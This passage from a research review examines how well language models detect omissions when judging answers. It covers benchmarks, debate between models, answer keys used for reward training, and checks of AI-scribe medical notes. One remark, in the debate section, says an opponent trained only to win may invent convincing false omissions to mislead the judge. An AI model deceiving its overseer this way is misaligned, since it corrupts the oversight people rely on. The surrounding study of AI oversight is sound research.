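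A reference answer makes judging considerably easier. In *SciEx*, Dinh, Mullov and colleagues (2024) gave seven language models computer-science exams from a German university, and lecturers marked the answers. The best model earned 59.4% of the available points. The researchers then used language models as graders, and in the best setting the grades had a correlation of 0.948 with the lecturers' marks. One of the three graders, Mixtral, had scored only 41.1% on the exams.

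But Dinh and colleagues put reference answers in the grading prompts, along with examples that a lecturer had already marked. In some settings, the examples included another model's answer to the same question. The graders could compare an answer with the reference even if they couldn't have written either. A correlation of 0.948 also doesn't mean that the grades matched the lecturers', since a grader that gave every answer 10 points too many would have a correlation of 1. So *SciEx* supports the claim that a weak solver can grade well when given the solution, which for judging completeness means being given the items to look for.

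Language-model judges may also disagree with human experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports a test of three models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on public procurement disputes. The models fell well short of the examining committee's expectations, and the grades that another language model gave them differed substantially from the committee's.

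The most direct comparison of the same models at answering and judging comes from Thailand. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), eight language models and 42 people answered three bar-exam questions, and the examiners were not told that any answers came from models. The same eight models then marked 15 of the answers using the official answer and the grading rules, as did three human examiners, A, B and C.

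Examiner A was much stricter than the others on a few answers. To measure how closely each model's marks matched the majority's, Akarajaradwong and colleagues averaged the model's correlations with B's and C's marks and subtracted its correlation with A's. This measure had a correlation of −0.34 with the models' exam scores, or −0.90 without one outlying model, which would mean that the marks of models with lower exam scores matched the majority's more closely. The researchers call the finding exploratory and note that it is not statistically significant.

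Eight examinees are too few to show much. The standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.34 runs from about −0.84 to +0.48, so the data are compatible with a strong negative relation, no relation, or a moderate positive one. The correlation of −0.90 is even less trustworthy because it was obtained by removing a model after seeing the results.

The measure also doesn't capture how well a model grades. Grok 4.1 Fast, the weakest examinee with 8 points out of 30, scored highest on it partly because its marks had a correlation of only 0.25 with A's. Claude 4.6 Opus, with 20 points, scored lower because it agreed fairly well with all three examiners (0.59, 0.74 and 0.72). In the published figures, each model's average correlation with the three examiners is positively related to its exam score, at about +0.68. That estimate is no more secure, since its interval runs from about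 −0.06 to +0.94, but the study gives no good reason to prefer weak solvers as judges.

Three of the answers that divided the Thai examiners reached the right conclusion without citing the legal provision that decided the case. Three leading models, which the researchers studied more closely, named the missing provision in all nine of their judgements. They didn't have to think of it themselves, because the official answer named it. The disagreement was over how much the omission mattered. Examiner A gave these answers 1 or 2 points out of 10, B and C gave them between 6 and 8, and the three models gave them between 5.5 and 7. A judge can therefore notice an omission and still give the answer a passing score.

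### An opponent that names the missing item

When there is no reference answer, another model could supply the candidates. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposing conclusions and a judge decides which is right. The hope is that a judge can follow an argument about a question it couldn't have answered alone.

To test completeness, one model would defend the contract review and the other would try to show that something is missing. Suppose the opponent points out that the client's liability has no upper limit. The judge then only has to decide whether this is a real problem and whether the review already mentions it. Recognition helps with both questions because the opponent has named the item. If the opponent could always find a missing item when there was one, the judge would never have to search the contract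 and could conclude that the review was complete if the opponent found nothing valid. The verdict could then be easy even if there were too many possible items for the judge to check.

With a less capable opponent, the outcome depends on both models. Suppose the opponent finds a real omission in half of all incomplete reviews and otherwise names a harmless clause that sounds like a problem. Suppose also that the judge accepts 95% of real omissions and 5% of false ones. It will then flag

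$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 50\%$$

of incomplete reviews and 5% of complete ones. A perfect judge would also flag 50% of the incomplete reviews, because it can't recognise an omission that nobody names. Letting the opponent raise more points could help it find more omissions, but it would also give the judge more chances to be misled. If the opponent raised ten false points against a complete review and the judge's errors were independent, the chance that the judge accepted at least one would be $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

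Experiments on debate have mostly tested choosing between given answers, which doesn't require either side to find a missing item. McAleese and colleagues note that earlier work mainly used multiple-choice questions about short science-fiction stories that the judges hadn't read. In one of those studies, judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Saunders and colleagues describe the results of earlier experiments with human debaters, on film reviews, physics problems and reading comprehension, as generally mixed. Tan and colleagues included a judge called ChatEval, in which several models debate before reaching a verdict, but those models were also comparing existing answers. The labelling experiment by Saunders and colleagues is closer to a debate about completeness, because the model proposed missing points and people decided whether to accept them, although nobody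 argued the other side.

Debate can therefore detect an omission only if the opponent can find the missing item and has a reason to name it. A copy of the model that wrote the review may miss the unlimited liability, because whatever kept the original from seeing it as a problem is likely to affect the copy too. A different model, or one with access to more information, is more likely to find it.

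The second condition depends on what developers reward. An opponent trained to produce short or agreeable replies may stop after one minor point, or agree that the review is complete. Training an opponent only to win encourages it to look for omissions, but if the judge is easy to mislead, it may do just as well by inventing a convincing one.

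## Do models notice missing items as readily as wrong ones?

Rereading a contract helps a judge only if the judge notices something the writer overlooked, so it matters why models overlook things. The clearest evidence comes from tasks in which a program can compute every item that belongs in the answer, because it is then clear which items are missing, and no model has to grade the result.

### Finding deleted lines

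In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 language models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. A short program could solve the task by comparing the two versions line by line. Because a model could get perfect recall by repeating the whole original, the researchers scored the answers with F1, which also penalises listing lines that were not deleted.

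The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on, averaged 71.2%. GPT-4o averaged 42.0%, and no model scored above 40% on pull requests. Three of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick, also did the opposite task, finding lines that the researchers had inserted from Harry Potter. In poems, all three had an F1 of about 99.5% on inserted lines, but 73.5%, 30.2% and 32.8%, respectively, on deleted lines.

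The contrast is striking, but the two tasks differ in more than whether lines were added or deleted. A model may spot a Harry Potter line in a poem without comparing the two copies, because the line looks out of place, but it can find a deleted line only by comparing them. Inserting lines by the same poet would have been a fairer test.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the difficulty comes from attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on relevant words elsewhere in its input. A deleted line, unlike an inserted one, leaves nothing in the edited copy for attention to pick out. To test this, they put a marker with the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Average scores rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick.

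This fits the attention hypothesis, but the markers also show where to look, which would help any reader. The deleted lines are still in the original copy, so a model could in principle search for each original line in the other copy. Whatever the explanation, a judge can't rely on markers because, as Fox and colleagues point out, anyone who knew where to put one would already have found the omission.

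A completeness judge doesn't need a high F1 score, because correctly naming one missing line is enough to prove the copy incomplete. But the models scored worse when fewer lines were missing, and answers that lack only one or two items are the hardest for a judge to recognize as incomplete. Part of that decline may come from how F1 is calculated, since a few wrong guesses lower precision more when there are few missing lines to find.

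These scores are also old. The website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* lists only the original 14 models, but *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a proposal for describing AI tests in a machine-readable format, includes a rerun with Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from 2025. With the original prompts, it scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on number sequences, but only 44.7% on pull requests. It found 99.9% of the lines missing from the pull requests, but scored low because it listed about 13 lines per pull request when fewer than 4 were missing. With a less specific prompt, it listed 26 and scored 23.4%.

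Claude 4 Sonnet's F1 over all the documents together was 71.3% on the first attempt and rose to 96.1% after the researchers split the job into smaller chunks, checked the output of each and repeated the ones that had failed. So by 2025 a model could find nearly every deleted line in a plain comparison, at least with this much supervision, and its remaining errors were mostly false reports. A judge that made so many false reports would probably flag many complete answers as incomplete.

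### Judging one word and listing them all

In *AbsenceBench*, the model compares two long texts. Chen and colleagues used much smaller tasks to separate two abilities a completeness judge might rely on: recognising an item that belongs in the answer and producing all such items.

Each of their 240 word-list questions contained 15 English words and a rule, such as "ends in 's'" or "has at least eight letters". To test judging, they showed a model one word at a time and asked whether the word fitted the rule. To test listing, they asked the same model to write out every word on the list that fitted. They repeated the experiment with lists of numbers and rules such as "is divisible by 3". The models had no reasoning budget, so had to begin the list immediately.

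The main results are for Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models in several sizes (3B means 3 billion parameters). All figures are F1 scores.

| Model | Words: judging | Words: listing | Numbers: judging | Numbers: listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.66 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.77 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

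Qwen2.5-72B made no errors when classifying a given number as even, prime or divisible by 3, but its lists of such numbers were often wrong. The model was given every candidate and could classify each one, so the difference cannot be due to a lack of knowledge or a failure to think of the candidate. Rewording the request raised the 14B model's word-list score slightly, to 0.57 at best, still well below its judging score.

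Stronger models had smaller gaps between their judging and listing scores. On word lists, again without reasoning, GPT-5.1 scored 0.93 for judging and 0.67 for listing, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.96 and 0.88. On number lists, Opus had the larger gap, at 0.14 compared with 0.04 for GPT-5.1.

The low listing scores reflect wrong words as well as missing ones. F1 falls when a list includes words that don't fit, and the models made many such errors. Chen and colleagues tested a version of the 7B model without the additional training that turns a model into a chat assistant. It listed 8.5 words on average when only 4.9 were correct, and its F1 was the same as the assistant's (0.38). This result also counts against the theory that models omit items because their developers trained them to be brief.

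### Going through the candidates

The gap nearly vanished for Qwen2.5-72B when the researchers asked it to write "yes" or "no" for every word on the list in a single response. Its F1 was 0.71, compared with 0.72 when it judged each word in a separate call and 0.48 when it listed the words freely. The 14B model also improved, from 0.48 to 0.59, but did better still with separate calls (0.73). So the large model's problem was mostly that a free list let it skip words without judging them.

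Repeating the task was less effective. A single free list by the 72B model, generated with some randomness, contained 54% of the correct words. If every word were equally likely to appear and the lists were independent, two lists combined would contain 79% of the correct words and four would contain 96%. The actual figures were 64% for two, 71% for four and 84% for sixteen, evidently because the model kept missing the same words. It had the knowledge to include them, since it recognised about 98% of the correct words when asked about each one. Asking about every candidate therefore fixes almost all misses of this kind, which rereading does little to reduce.

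Another remedy is to check the list with a program. Chen and colleagues gave the models the same word-list rules and asked for a Python function that tests whether a word fits. When they ran these functions over the lists, the F1 was 0.999 for the 3B and 14B models and 0.978 for the 7B model. Even a small model that made very poor lists could express the rule almost perfectly. The rule was in the prompt, though, so the model only had to translate it into code.

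Reasoning had a similar effect. With a low reasoning budget, GPT-5.1's listing score on word lists rose from 0.673 to 0.976, and its gap between judging and listing fell from 0.259 to 0.008, which is indistinguishable from zero. Opus 4.8 reached 0.964, leaving a gap of 0.035. This is probably because a model with room to write can test each word before giving its list.

### Synonyms and program tests

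Chen and colleagues used WordNet, a dictionary database, to set a task with no rule to apply. They gave the models a definition and an example sentence and asked for every English word with that meaning. The models again did better at judging than at listing. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, had an F1 score of 0.79 for judging and 0.19 for listing. The size of this gap is unreliable, because WordNet lacks some synonyms and a model loses marks for listing them.

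The researchers expected that a model could close the gap by checking its own suggestions. They had each model write ten lists, then asked it to judge every word in the combined pool. (The paper's labelling is inconsistent, but the scores suggest that this was the synonym task.) For the 72B model, a single list contained 42% of the correct words and the pool contained 49%, so most of the words missing from one list were missing from the other nine too. The final selection was no better than a single list, with an F1 of 0.14 against 0.17. The model judged well when the researchers supplied the wrong candidates, but poorly when the wrong candidates were its own near misses. A completeness judge that has to think of missing items itself must also judge its own near misses.

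Programming tests are a more practical case. A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones, so it implicitly defines which programs are acceptable. For 164 short Python problems, the researchers collected 1,560 correct solutions and 904 wrong ones, using existing thorough tests to tell them apart. They compared two ways for a model to judge these solutions: reading each one, and writing a test suite to run on them.

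Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.90 at judging, and its test suites scored 0.59. The solutions the suites accepted were nearly always correct, but they accepted only 42% of the correct solutions. The smaller models' suites accepted between 19% and 33%.

These suites are incomplete in the sense that they reject some correct programs, but usually because something in the suite is wrong, not because something is missing. One task was to separate groups of brackets in a text. The 14B model wrote a test requiring an error message for malformed input, which the task never mentions, so the suite rejected even the official solution. Of 164 suites by this model, 70% ran properly but rejected the official solution because at least one expected result was wrong. Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as the same failure as leaving a word off a list.

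Reasoning helped less reliably with test suites. On 80 of the problems, it raised the F1 of Opus 4.8's suites from 0.65 to 0.86 and cut the gap with judging from 0.27 to 0.10. GPT-5.1's suites went from 0.56 to 0.48, a fall within the margin of error, so the experiment shows no benefit from reasoning for GPT-5.1 but doesn't establish that it did harm. A reasoning model can apply the stated rule to each word in a word list, but for a test suite it has to work out from a description what the program should do, and writing more gives it more chances to invent requirements.

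A known correct solution makes most of these suites usable. The simplest method is to discard any suite that rejects that solution. For the four Qwen2.5 models, this reduced the share of correct solutions wrongly rejected from 58–81% to 1–5%, but only 20–39% of the suites remained.

Repairing the rejected suites makes many more of them usable. The researchers ran the official solution on the model's chosen inputs and replaced each wrong expected output with the real one. The share of the 14B model's suites that passed the check rose from 21% to 69%, and the passing suites still caught 94.6% of wrong solutions. So the model had miscalculated the outputs but was good at deciding what to check, which might seem the harder task for a completeness judge. However, the wrong solutions all came from two Qwen models, and other mistakes might have been harder to catch. The repaired suites also wrongly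 rejected 3.6% of correct solutions by Qwen models but 7.5% of those by other models, so the suites may partly reflect the habits of their own model family. Both methods need a correct solution in advance, which a developer may not have.

### Reviewing a key with planted errors

Chen and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a completeness judge's job, in which a model had to correct a finished answer key. They prepared three versions of each WordNet synonym set: one unchanged, one with two wrong words added and one with two correct words deleted. The model had to say which words to remove and which to add. They counted a planted error as caught if the model named the wrong word for removal or the deleted word for addition.

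Qwen2.5-7B caught 71% of the wrong words and 10% of the deleted ones. The 14B model caught 86% and 15%. These results fit the argument that a reviewer has to think of missing items unaided. The 72B model caught 86% of the wrong words and 38% of the deleted ones, but it recovered more of the deleted words largely by suggesting more words. It suggested an average of 5.5 additions to each key that was already complete, compared with about 1.1 for the smaller models.

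The raw rates exaggerate how well the models review, because every model also removed words from correct keys. For a fairer comparison, the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.1 and subtracted the rate at which it made the same kind of edit to correct keys. They also ran a version with word lists, in which the reviewer could see the rule and all 15 candidates.

| Task | Planted error | Caught | Same kind of edit to a correct key | Difference (95% interval) |
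|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word lists | Wrong word added | 94% | 64% | +0.30 (0.22 to 0.40) |
| Word lists | Correct word deleted | 64% | 54% | +0.09 (−0.01 to 0.20) |
| Synonyms | Wrong word added | 86% | 65% | +0.20 (0.13 to 0.27) |
| Synonyms | Correct word deleted | 57% | 84% | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.21) |

On word lists, GPT-5.1 detected wrong words clearly more often than it raised false alarms. For deleted words, the difference between the two rates was too small to distinguish from zero, even though finding them only required reading through 15 printed words. A developer who treated GPT-5.1's suggested additions as a sign that a key was incomplete would get a false alarm on more than half of the complete keys.

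The two rates in the subtraction are counted differently. To catch a deletion, the reviewer has to name the deleted word, but any addition to a correct key counts as a false alarm. The difference for synonyms can therefore be negative, since the reviewer could suggest countless words and only two count. For a judge that only has to return "complete" or "incomplete", the relevant detection rate is how often it adds anything to an incomplete key. This could be higher than 64% or 57%, so the table may understate how well GPT-5.1 would do at giving verdicts. The gap between wrong and missing words on the word lists is harder to explain this way, because the possible additions were few and printed on the page.

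The researchers also describe a school-assessment system they ran, in which models wrote answer keys and then reviewed them. A commercial AI grader attributed 316 failures to missing answers in the key and 33 to wrong ones. Over the review rounds, wrong answers became rarer and omissions more common. But when the same grader rechecked questions of this type that it had failed, it repeated its verdict only 25% of the time, so the roughly ten-to-one ratio is weak evidence at best.

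Chen and colleagues didn't tell the reviewer how many words the key should contain, give it a checklist of meanings to cover, let it look things up, or combine several different models, and they accept that such help could narrow the gap. They also tested reasoning only for making lists and writing test suites. With reasoning, GPT-5.1 could list the right words almost perfectly, so it could presumably review a word-list key by making its own list and comparing the two. If so, its poor result in the review reflects how it approached the task rather than the limit of its ability.

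The view that judging is easier than solving therefore holds when someone names the candidate item. In nearly every comparison, models recognised a correct item more reliably than they produced the full set. This advantage mostly disappeared in the review, where the model had to find the missing words itself. The view that a judge must be able to solve the task explains that result better, though being able to solve it isn't enough. GPT-5.1 could solve the word-list task with reasoning but still missed deleted words when it simply read the key.

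So part of the deficit comes from procedure, and a developer can remove that part by making the judge decide about each candidate or run a program that does. This works when the prompt contains the candidates and a rule for testing them. For synonyms, more attempts and self-checking didn't help, and for test suites, reasoning helped one of two models. No experiment here tested a reasoning model on synonyms, so reasoning might close some of that gap too. Finding every problem in a contract is more like the synonym task than the word lists.

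### Training on an incomplete key

Omissions in an answer key matter more when developers use the key to train another model. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained receives a reward when its answer is in the key. It therefore gets no reward for a correct answer that the key omits, and it gets one for a wrong answer that the key includes.

Chen and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost with a model-written key by training Qwen2.5-3B under identical conditions with a key written by the 14B model and with an exact reference key. In the number task, the 3B model had to name a whole number that fitted a rule, such as lying between 20 and 80 and being divisible by 3 or 5. The 14B model's key contained 93% of the correct numbers and almost no wrong ones. Accuracy was 95.3% after training with that key and 97.2% with the reference key. The loss of 1.9 points is small, but the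 reference key gave higher accuracy in all six repetitions.

For synonyms, the written key contained only 51% of the correct words, and the loss was 18.5 points (72.6% against 91.1%). This probably overstates the harm, because the researchers used WordNet both as the reference key and to score the results. A model trained on the written key would lose points for real synonyms that WordNet lacks.

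Omissions also seem to have caused less of this loss than wrong entries did. The key lacked about half of the correct words, but only about 12% of the trained model's correct answers went unrewarded, because the model mostly gave common words that the key contained. By contrast, before training, about a quarter of the answers that the key would have rewarded were wrong by WordNet's standard. The researchers had predicted that training would make the model stop giving correct answers that were missing from the key, but this didn't happen in their fairly short runs. A developer who looked only at the rewards would have noticed none of these problems, because the model's score against the key it was trained on kept improving.

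## Checking an answer against its source document

Omissions ought to be easier to find when the judge can read the source document that the answer summarises. Fox and colleagues tested this on doctors' notes drafted by AI scribes, products that listen to medical consultations. In three earlier audits by human reviewers, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in such notes. Evaluators often check the notes with a judge that reads both the note and the consultation transcript, so a judge that can't detect omissions would miss the most common kind of error.

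### Removing a fact with certainty

The researchers needed notes that were known to lack a particular fact. The clinicians' own notes, which two public collections of simulated consultations supply, would have been a flawed answer key. A model compared 98 of these notes with their transcripts and found, in every note, at least one discrepancy that could affect the patient's care or how a reader understood the case. It found an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Most were missing facts. Others were guesses recorded as certain, as when "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. The model applied a strict standard, and one collection's notes are brief by design, so the counts may be high. Still, a judge using a key with gaps like these would miss the same omissions in an AI note.

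Fox and colleagues therefore built the key from the transcripts:

1. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and gave a supporting quotation for each fact. Further model calls audited the list. On consultations that the researchers had written themselves, this method recovered 646 of the 650 facts on their own lists.
2. Models repaired the clinician's note until it agreed with the list. The repaired note served as the complete version.
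3. A model located every place where the note stated a chosen fact. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place.
4. The researchers deleted the fact, either everywhere or only from its main place.
5. Models from two different families checked that the deletion had worked, that no other fact had gone with it, and that the note still read naturally.

Only 71 of 126 attempts to completely remove a fact passed the last step. The others usually failed because some trace of the fact remained or the note had visibly been cut.

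The finished benchmark has 500 pairs of notes, and the researchers used 495 of them in the main tests. In 293 of these pairs the flawed note omits a fact, and in the other 202 it contains an added or altered one. Of the 293 omissions, 150 leave nothing of the fact in the note, 86 leave a fragment, and 57 leave a full restatement elsewhere in the note. The researchers used another 112 complete notes to measure false alarms. They judged completeness against the list of facts, and 17 of the 98 repaired clinicians' notes still failed the strictest check, so a few apparent false alarms may be correct.

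### Eight whole-answer judges

The judge was GPT-5.4 with no reasoning budget, a setting the researchers chose to match the cost and speed limits of routine checking. They built eight versions by varying three things. The judge checked either accuracy alone, meaning whether the transcript supports the note, or both accuracy and whether anything important was missing. It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10. The researchers used either a single answer or eight combined.

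| What the judge checks | Answer | Votes | Paired discrimination, commissions | Paired discrimination, omissions | Omissions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Accuracy | yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Accuracy and completeness | yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy and completeness | yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
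| Accuracy | score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Accuracy | score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Accuracy and completeness | score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Accuracy and completeness | score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

All eight judges scored far higher on errors of commission (0.79 to 0.94) than on omissions (0.50 to 0.63). Four of them had no instruction to look for omissions, so their low scores there are unsurprising. The other four had that instruction and still scored only 0.54 to 0.63.

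The best version, in the last row, did somewhat better when the deletion left no trace (0.690) than when it left a fragment (0.607), and was close to chance when a restatement remained (0.526). It also did better on critical facts (0.683) than on peripheral ones (0.568). The judge therefore had some ability to detect omissions, but none of the eight versions was usable on single notes by the researchers' standard, which allows a false-alarm rate of at most 10%.

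The team built the commission pairs in an earlier round than most of the omission pairs, so differences in construction could explain part of the gap. They seem unlikely to explain much of it, because the gap grew slightly when the researchers counted only the newer omissions. The best judge also scored 0.827 on a separate set of medical texts in which physicians had labelled the errors, all of which were wrong statements.

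### Why flagging more is not detecting better

Telling the judge to check completeness as well as accuracy seems to help a great deal. In the yes/no version with eight votes, detection rose from 9.6% to 42.3%. But false alarms rose from 7.4% to 32.1%. Suppose that half of all notes are incomplete:

| Instruction | Detection | False alarms | Share of flagged notes that are incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
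| Accuracy | 9.6% | 7.4% | 9.6 / (9.6 + 7.4) = 56% |
| Accuracy and completeness | 42.3% | 32.1% | 42.3 / (42.3 + 32.1) = 57% |

A flag from either judge is barely more informative than a coin toss. The new instruction produced more than four times as many flags, but their quality was almost the same, and the AUC rose only from 0.51 to 0.56.

The physician-labelled texts show the same effect more clearly, because they contain no omissions. When the prompt included a completeness instruction, the judge flagged 97% of flawed texts, up from 88%, and 73% of correct texts, up from 53%. The AUCs for the two prompts were 0.800 and 0.811, so the judge flagged more texts without getting better at telling flawed texts from correct ones.

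By contrast, the judge flagged fewer notes of both kinds when it gave a score instead of a yes/no verdict. Combining eight answers improved paired discrimination least, by 0.036 on average, compared with about 0.05 for each of the other two changes.

One change of wording did raise detection without raising false alarms. Fox and colleagues carried out the study at Composo, a company that runs an accuracy judge whose prompt says omissions are not errors. Deleting that sentence didn't help, but replacing it with an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised detection from 16.4% to 25.6%, while false alarms stayed at 12.1%. That false-alarm rate is still above the 10% limit, and paired discrimination on omissions was only 0.556.

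The researchers also used GEPA, an optimisation method in which a model reads a judge's mistakes, rewrites the judge's prompt, and keeps the rewrites that score better. In one search, the winning prompt detected 25.0% of omissions in the 20 consultations used to select it, against 2.1% for the original prompt. On 47 new consultations, with eight votes, it detected 8.4% and the original 13.0%, with the same false-alarm rate. The first result alone would have led a developer to adopt a prompt that was no better and possibly worse. All the candidate prompts ran without a reasoning budget, so the search couldn't identify a prompt that works only with one.

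### Listing the facts before reading the note

List-then-check replaces the question "is anything missing?" with a series of questions about particular facts. Suppose a patient mentions an allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic, and the note leaves it out. In the researchers' version, the judge would find the omission as follows:

1. **Extract.** A model (Claude Opus 5) reads only the transcript and lists about 39 clinically relevant facts, including the allergy. It never sees the note, so the note can't influence the list.
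2. **Audit and grade.** A second model (GPT-5.5) removes facts that are unsupported, duplicated or out of place in a note, which leaves about 38. It grades each of these as critical, supporting or peripheral. The allergy is critical.
3. **Check.** The judge, again GPT-5.4, receives the note and the list without the grades. For each fact, it decides whether the note contains it fully, partly or not at all.
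4. **Look again.** GPT-5.5 rechecks every fact that the judge called absent. It can overturn the verdict only by quoting the passage that contains the fact, and a program confirms that the passage is really in the note.
5. **Decide.** The program flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

This procedure detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions (72 of 293) and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones (3 of 112). It detected 39.7% of the omissions graded critical. Fox and colleagues chose the final rule after examining the verdicts for some of these notes, which could have made its results look better. But the rule detected 27.8% of the omissions in the remaining notes, so there is no sign that they fitted it to the notes they had seen.

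The rule matters as much as the verdicts. A more common approach averages the verdicts and flags notes with a low average. If 38 facts count equally, a note that omits only the allergy gets 37/38, or 0.97, while a note that omits two minor details gets 0.95. Any cutoff that flags the first note will also flag the second. The researchers gave critical facts four times the weight of peripheral ones, but complete notes still averaged 0.953 and incomplete notes 0.929. A cutoff on the average detected 7.6% of omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, while the rule detected 20.6% from the same verdicts.

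Using a looser criterion for flagging notes didn't work. When the program also flagged notes that lacked a supporting fact, detection rose to 59.0%, but false alarms rose to 35.7% because good notes routinely leave out such facts.

The procedure is also poor at finding commissions, such as an invented symptom. Adding one doesn't remove any fact from the note, so the average hardly changes. The procedure's paired discrimination on commissions was only 0.661. A developer would need a separate accuracy judge to catch them.

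### The same steps in one prompt

One prompt from the researchers' first GEPA search instructs the judge to mentally list the important facts in the transcript and then check the note for each. Without a reasoning budget, the judge detected 23.0% of omissions with 21.9% false alarms, which is no better than guessing. With a large reasoning budget, it gave nearly every complete note exactly 10 out of 10, so the researchers could flag any lower score. The majority verdict of three such runs detected 36.9% of all omissions and 58.9% of critical ones, with 6.2% false alarms.

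A single call cost about 5 cents per note, compared with 45 cents for the longer procedure when each consultation has one note. The detection rate above takes three calls, which would cost about 15 cents. The longer procedure is more practical in one respect: its flag identifies the missing fact, so a doctor can check whether the note mentions an allergy, for example, instead of rereading everything. The single prompt also makes the judge list what is missing, but Fox and colleagues based the flag only on the score.

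Neither method is nearly reliable enough to certify that a note is complete, since even the better one passes almost two thirds of the notes with a known omission.

### Separating the list, the verdicts and the reasoning

List-then-check differs from a whole-answer judge in several ways. To separate the effects of these differences, the researchers compared judges on 131 omission pairs from the 47 consultations they had kept out of the prompt searches.

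| Judge | Paired discrimination, omissions |
|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.570 |
| One overall score, with the list of facts in the prompt | 0.634 |
| One overall score, with a large reasoning budget | 0.670 |
| One overall score, with both | 0.699 |
| A present/absent verdict on each fact, no reasoning | 0.786 |

Giving the judge the list closed about 30% of the gap between the first row and the last. Requiring a separate verdict on each fact closed most of the rest. This resembles the word-list experiment, in which Qwen2.5-72B did much better once it had to write "yes" or "no" for every word. An overall score also discards information. Even with the list, the judge used only four different scores for 198 notes.

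The 30% is a rough estimate. The second and fourth rows come from single runs, and three runs of the first judge ranged from 0.508 to 0.603. The last judge also used a slightly longer list, without the audit.

The kind of list matters too. G-Eval, a judge that scores a text on several general qualities, reached only 0.568 on the full set of omissions, so dividing the judgement into criteria wasn't enough. A checklist of about 25 items written for each consultation reached 0.647, and a simple method that extracted about 62 facts reached 0.817. But that method's standard rule, which flags any note that doesn't fully cover every fact, also flagged 98.7% of complete notes.

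Reasoning raised discrimination by about 0.10 for the plain judge and 0.12 for the evolved prompt, but by 0.01 for a carefully written prompt with eight worked examples. The judges also became better at detecting commissions, so the gap between omissions and commissions remained.

Fox and colleagues argue that listing the facts explains the improvement, because they designed one method around it and the optimiser arrived at the other separately. The evidence is weaker for the single prompt. With the same reasoning budget, the plain judge did just as well in paired discrimination (0.670 against 0.669) without being told to list anything, so the single prompt may have succeeded mostly because of the reasoning budget. The researchers didn't test whether the plain judge would also give complete notes a perfect score, which would allow a usable cutoff.

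### Does the test favour the method?

The good result for list-then-check could reflect a match between the test and the method. The researchers made the omissions by listing the facts in a transcript and removing one. List-then-check also starts by listing the facts in a transcript, then looks for each. Claude Opus 5 made both lists, and GPT-5.5 helped check the omissions and audit the procedure's facts.

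Fox and colleagues reply with three pieces of evidence. First, the simple recipe used different prompts and had GPT-5.4 extract the facts. It reached 0.801 on the held-out pairs, about the same as their own method. Second, their extraction method had recovered nearly all the facts on lists that people wrote. Third, a physician reviewed ten notes on which list-then-check and the best whole-answer judge disagreed. The physician didn't know which judge had given which verdict, and agreed with list-then-check on all ten.

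The first two replies make it unlikely that the result depends on one model or set of prompts. The third, with its score of ten out of ten, is less persuasive than it sounds. The physician was the lead author and had designed the study, and in six of the ten cases he was confirming the absence of a fact that the team had deliberately removed. All ten cases also came from notes on which the two judges disagreed, so they don't show how often either judge is right overall.

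None of the replies shows whether a clinician would consider the missing facts faults in the note, which the researchers call the main unresolved question about their omission results. The test counts a fact as missing if it was in the transcript and on the list, and list-then-check uses much the same standard. The physician graded ten of the facts that had triggered a flag. He at first agreed that only one was critical, but agreed on six after seeing the model's reasons. He thought all ten mattered clinically, which supports the flags but not the exact grades.

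### Facts that appear twice

Both methods failed when the note restated the deleted fact elsewhere. List-then-check flagged none of these 57 notes, and the single prompt flagged 4, about as many as its false-alarm rate would produce.

Whether this is a failure depends on what the note is for. If completeness means only that the note contains every fact, these notes are complete and a judge should pass them. Excluding these notes, the detection rates are 31% for list-then-check (72 of 236) and 44% for the single prompt (104 of 236). But in 55 of the 61 restatement pairs in the whole collection, the remaining mention of the fact is under a different heading, and a doctor who looks for an examination finding under "Examination" may not notice it in the plan. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each part of the note separately; the fact would then count as misplaced.

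### Real notes

In a companion study, the same team had collected notes from three commercial scribes, and a panel of language models had verified errors in them. The researchers ran three judges, with the same cutoffs as before, on 87 notes with a verified omission and 174 in which the panel had found no errors.

| Judge | Detection, constructed notes | False alarms, constructed notes | Detection, real notes | False alarms, real notes |
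|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best whole-answer judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| List-then-check | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
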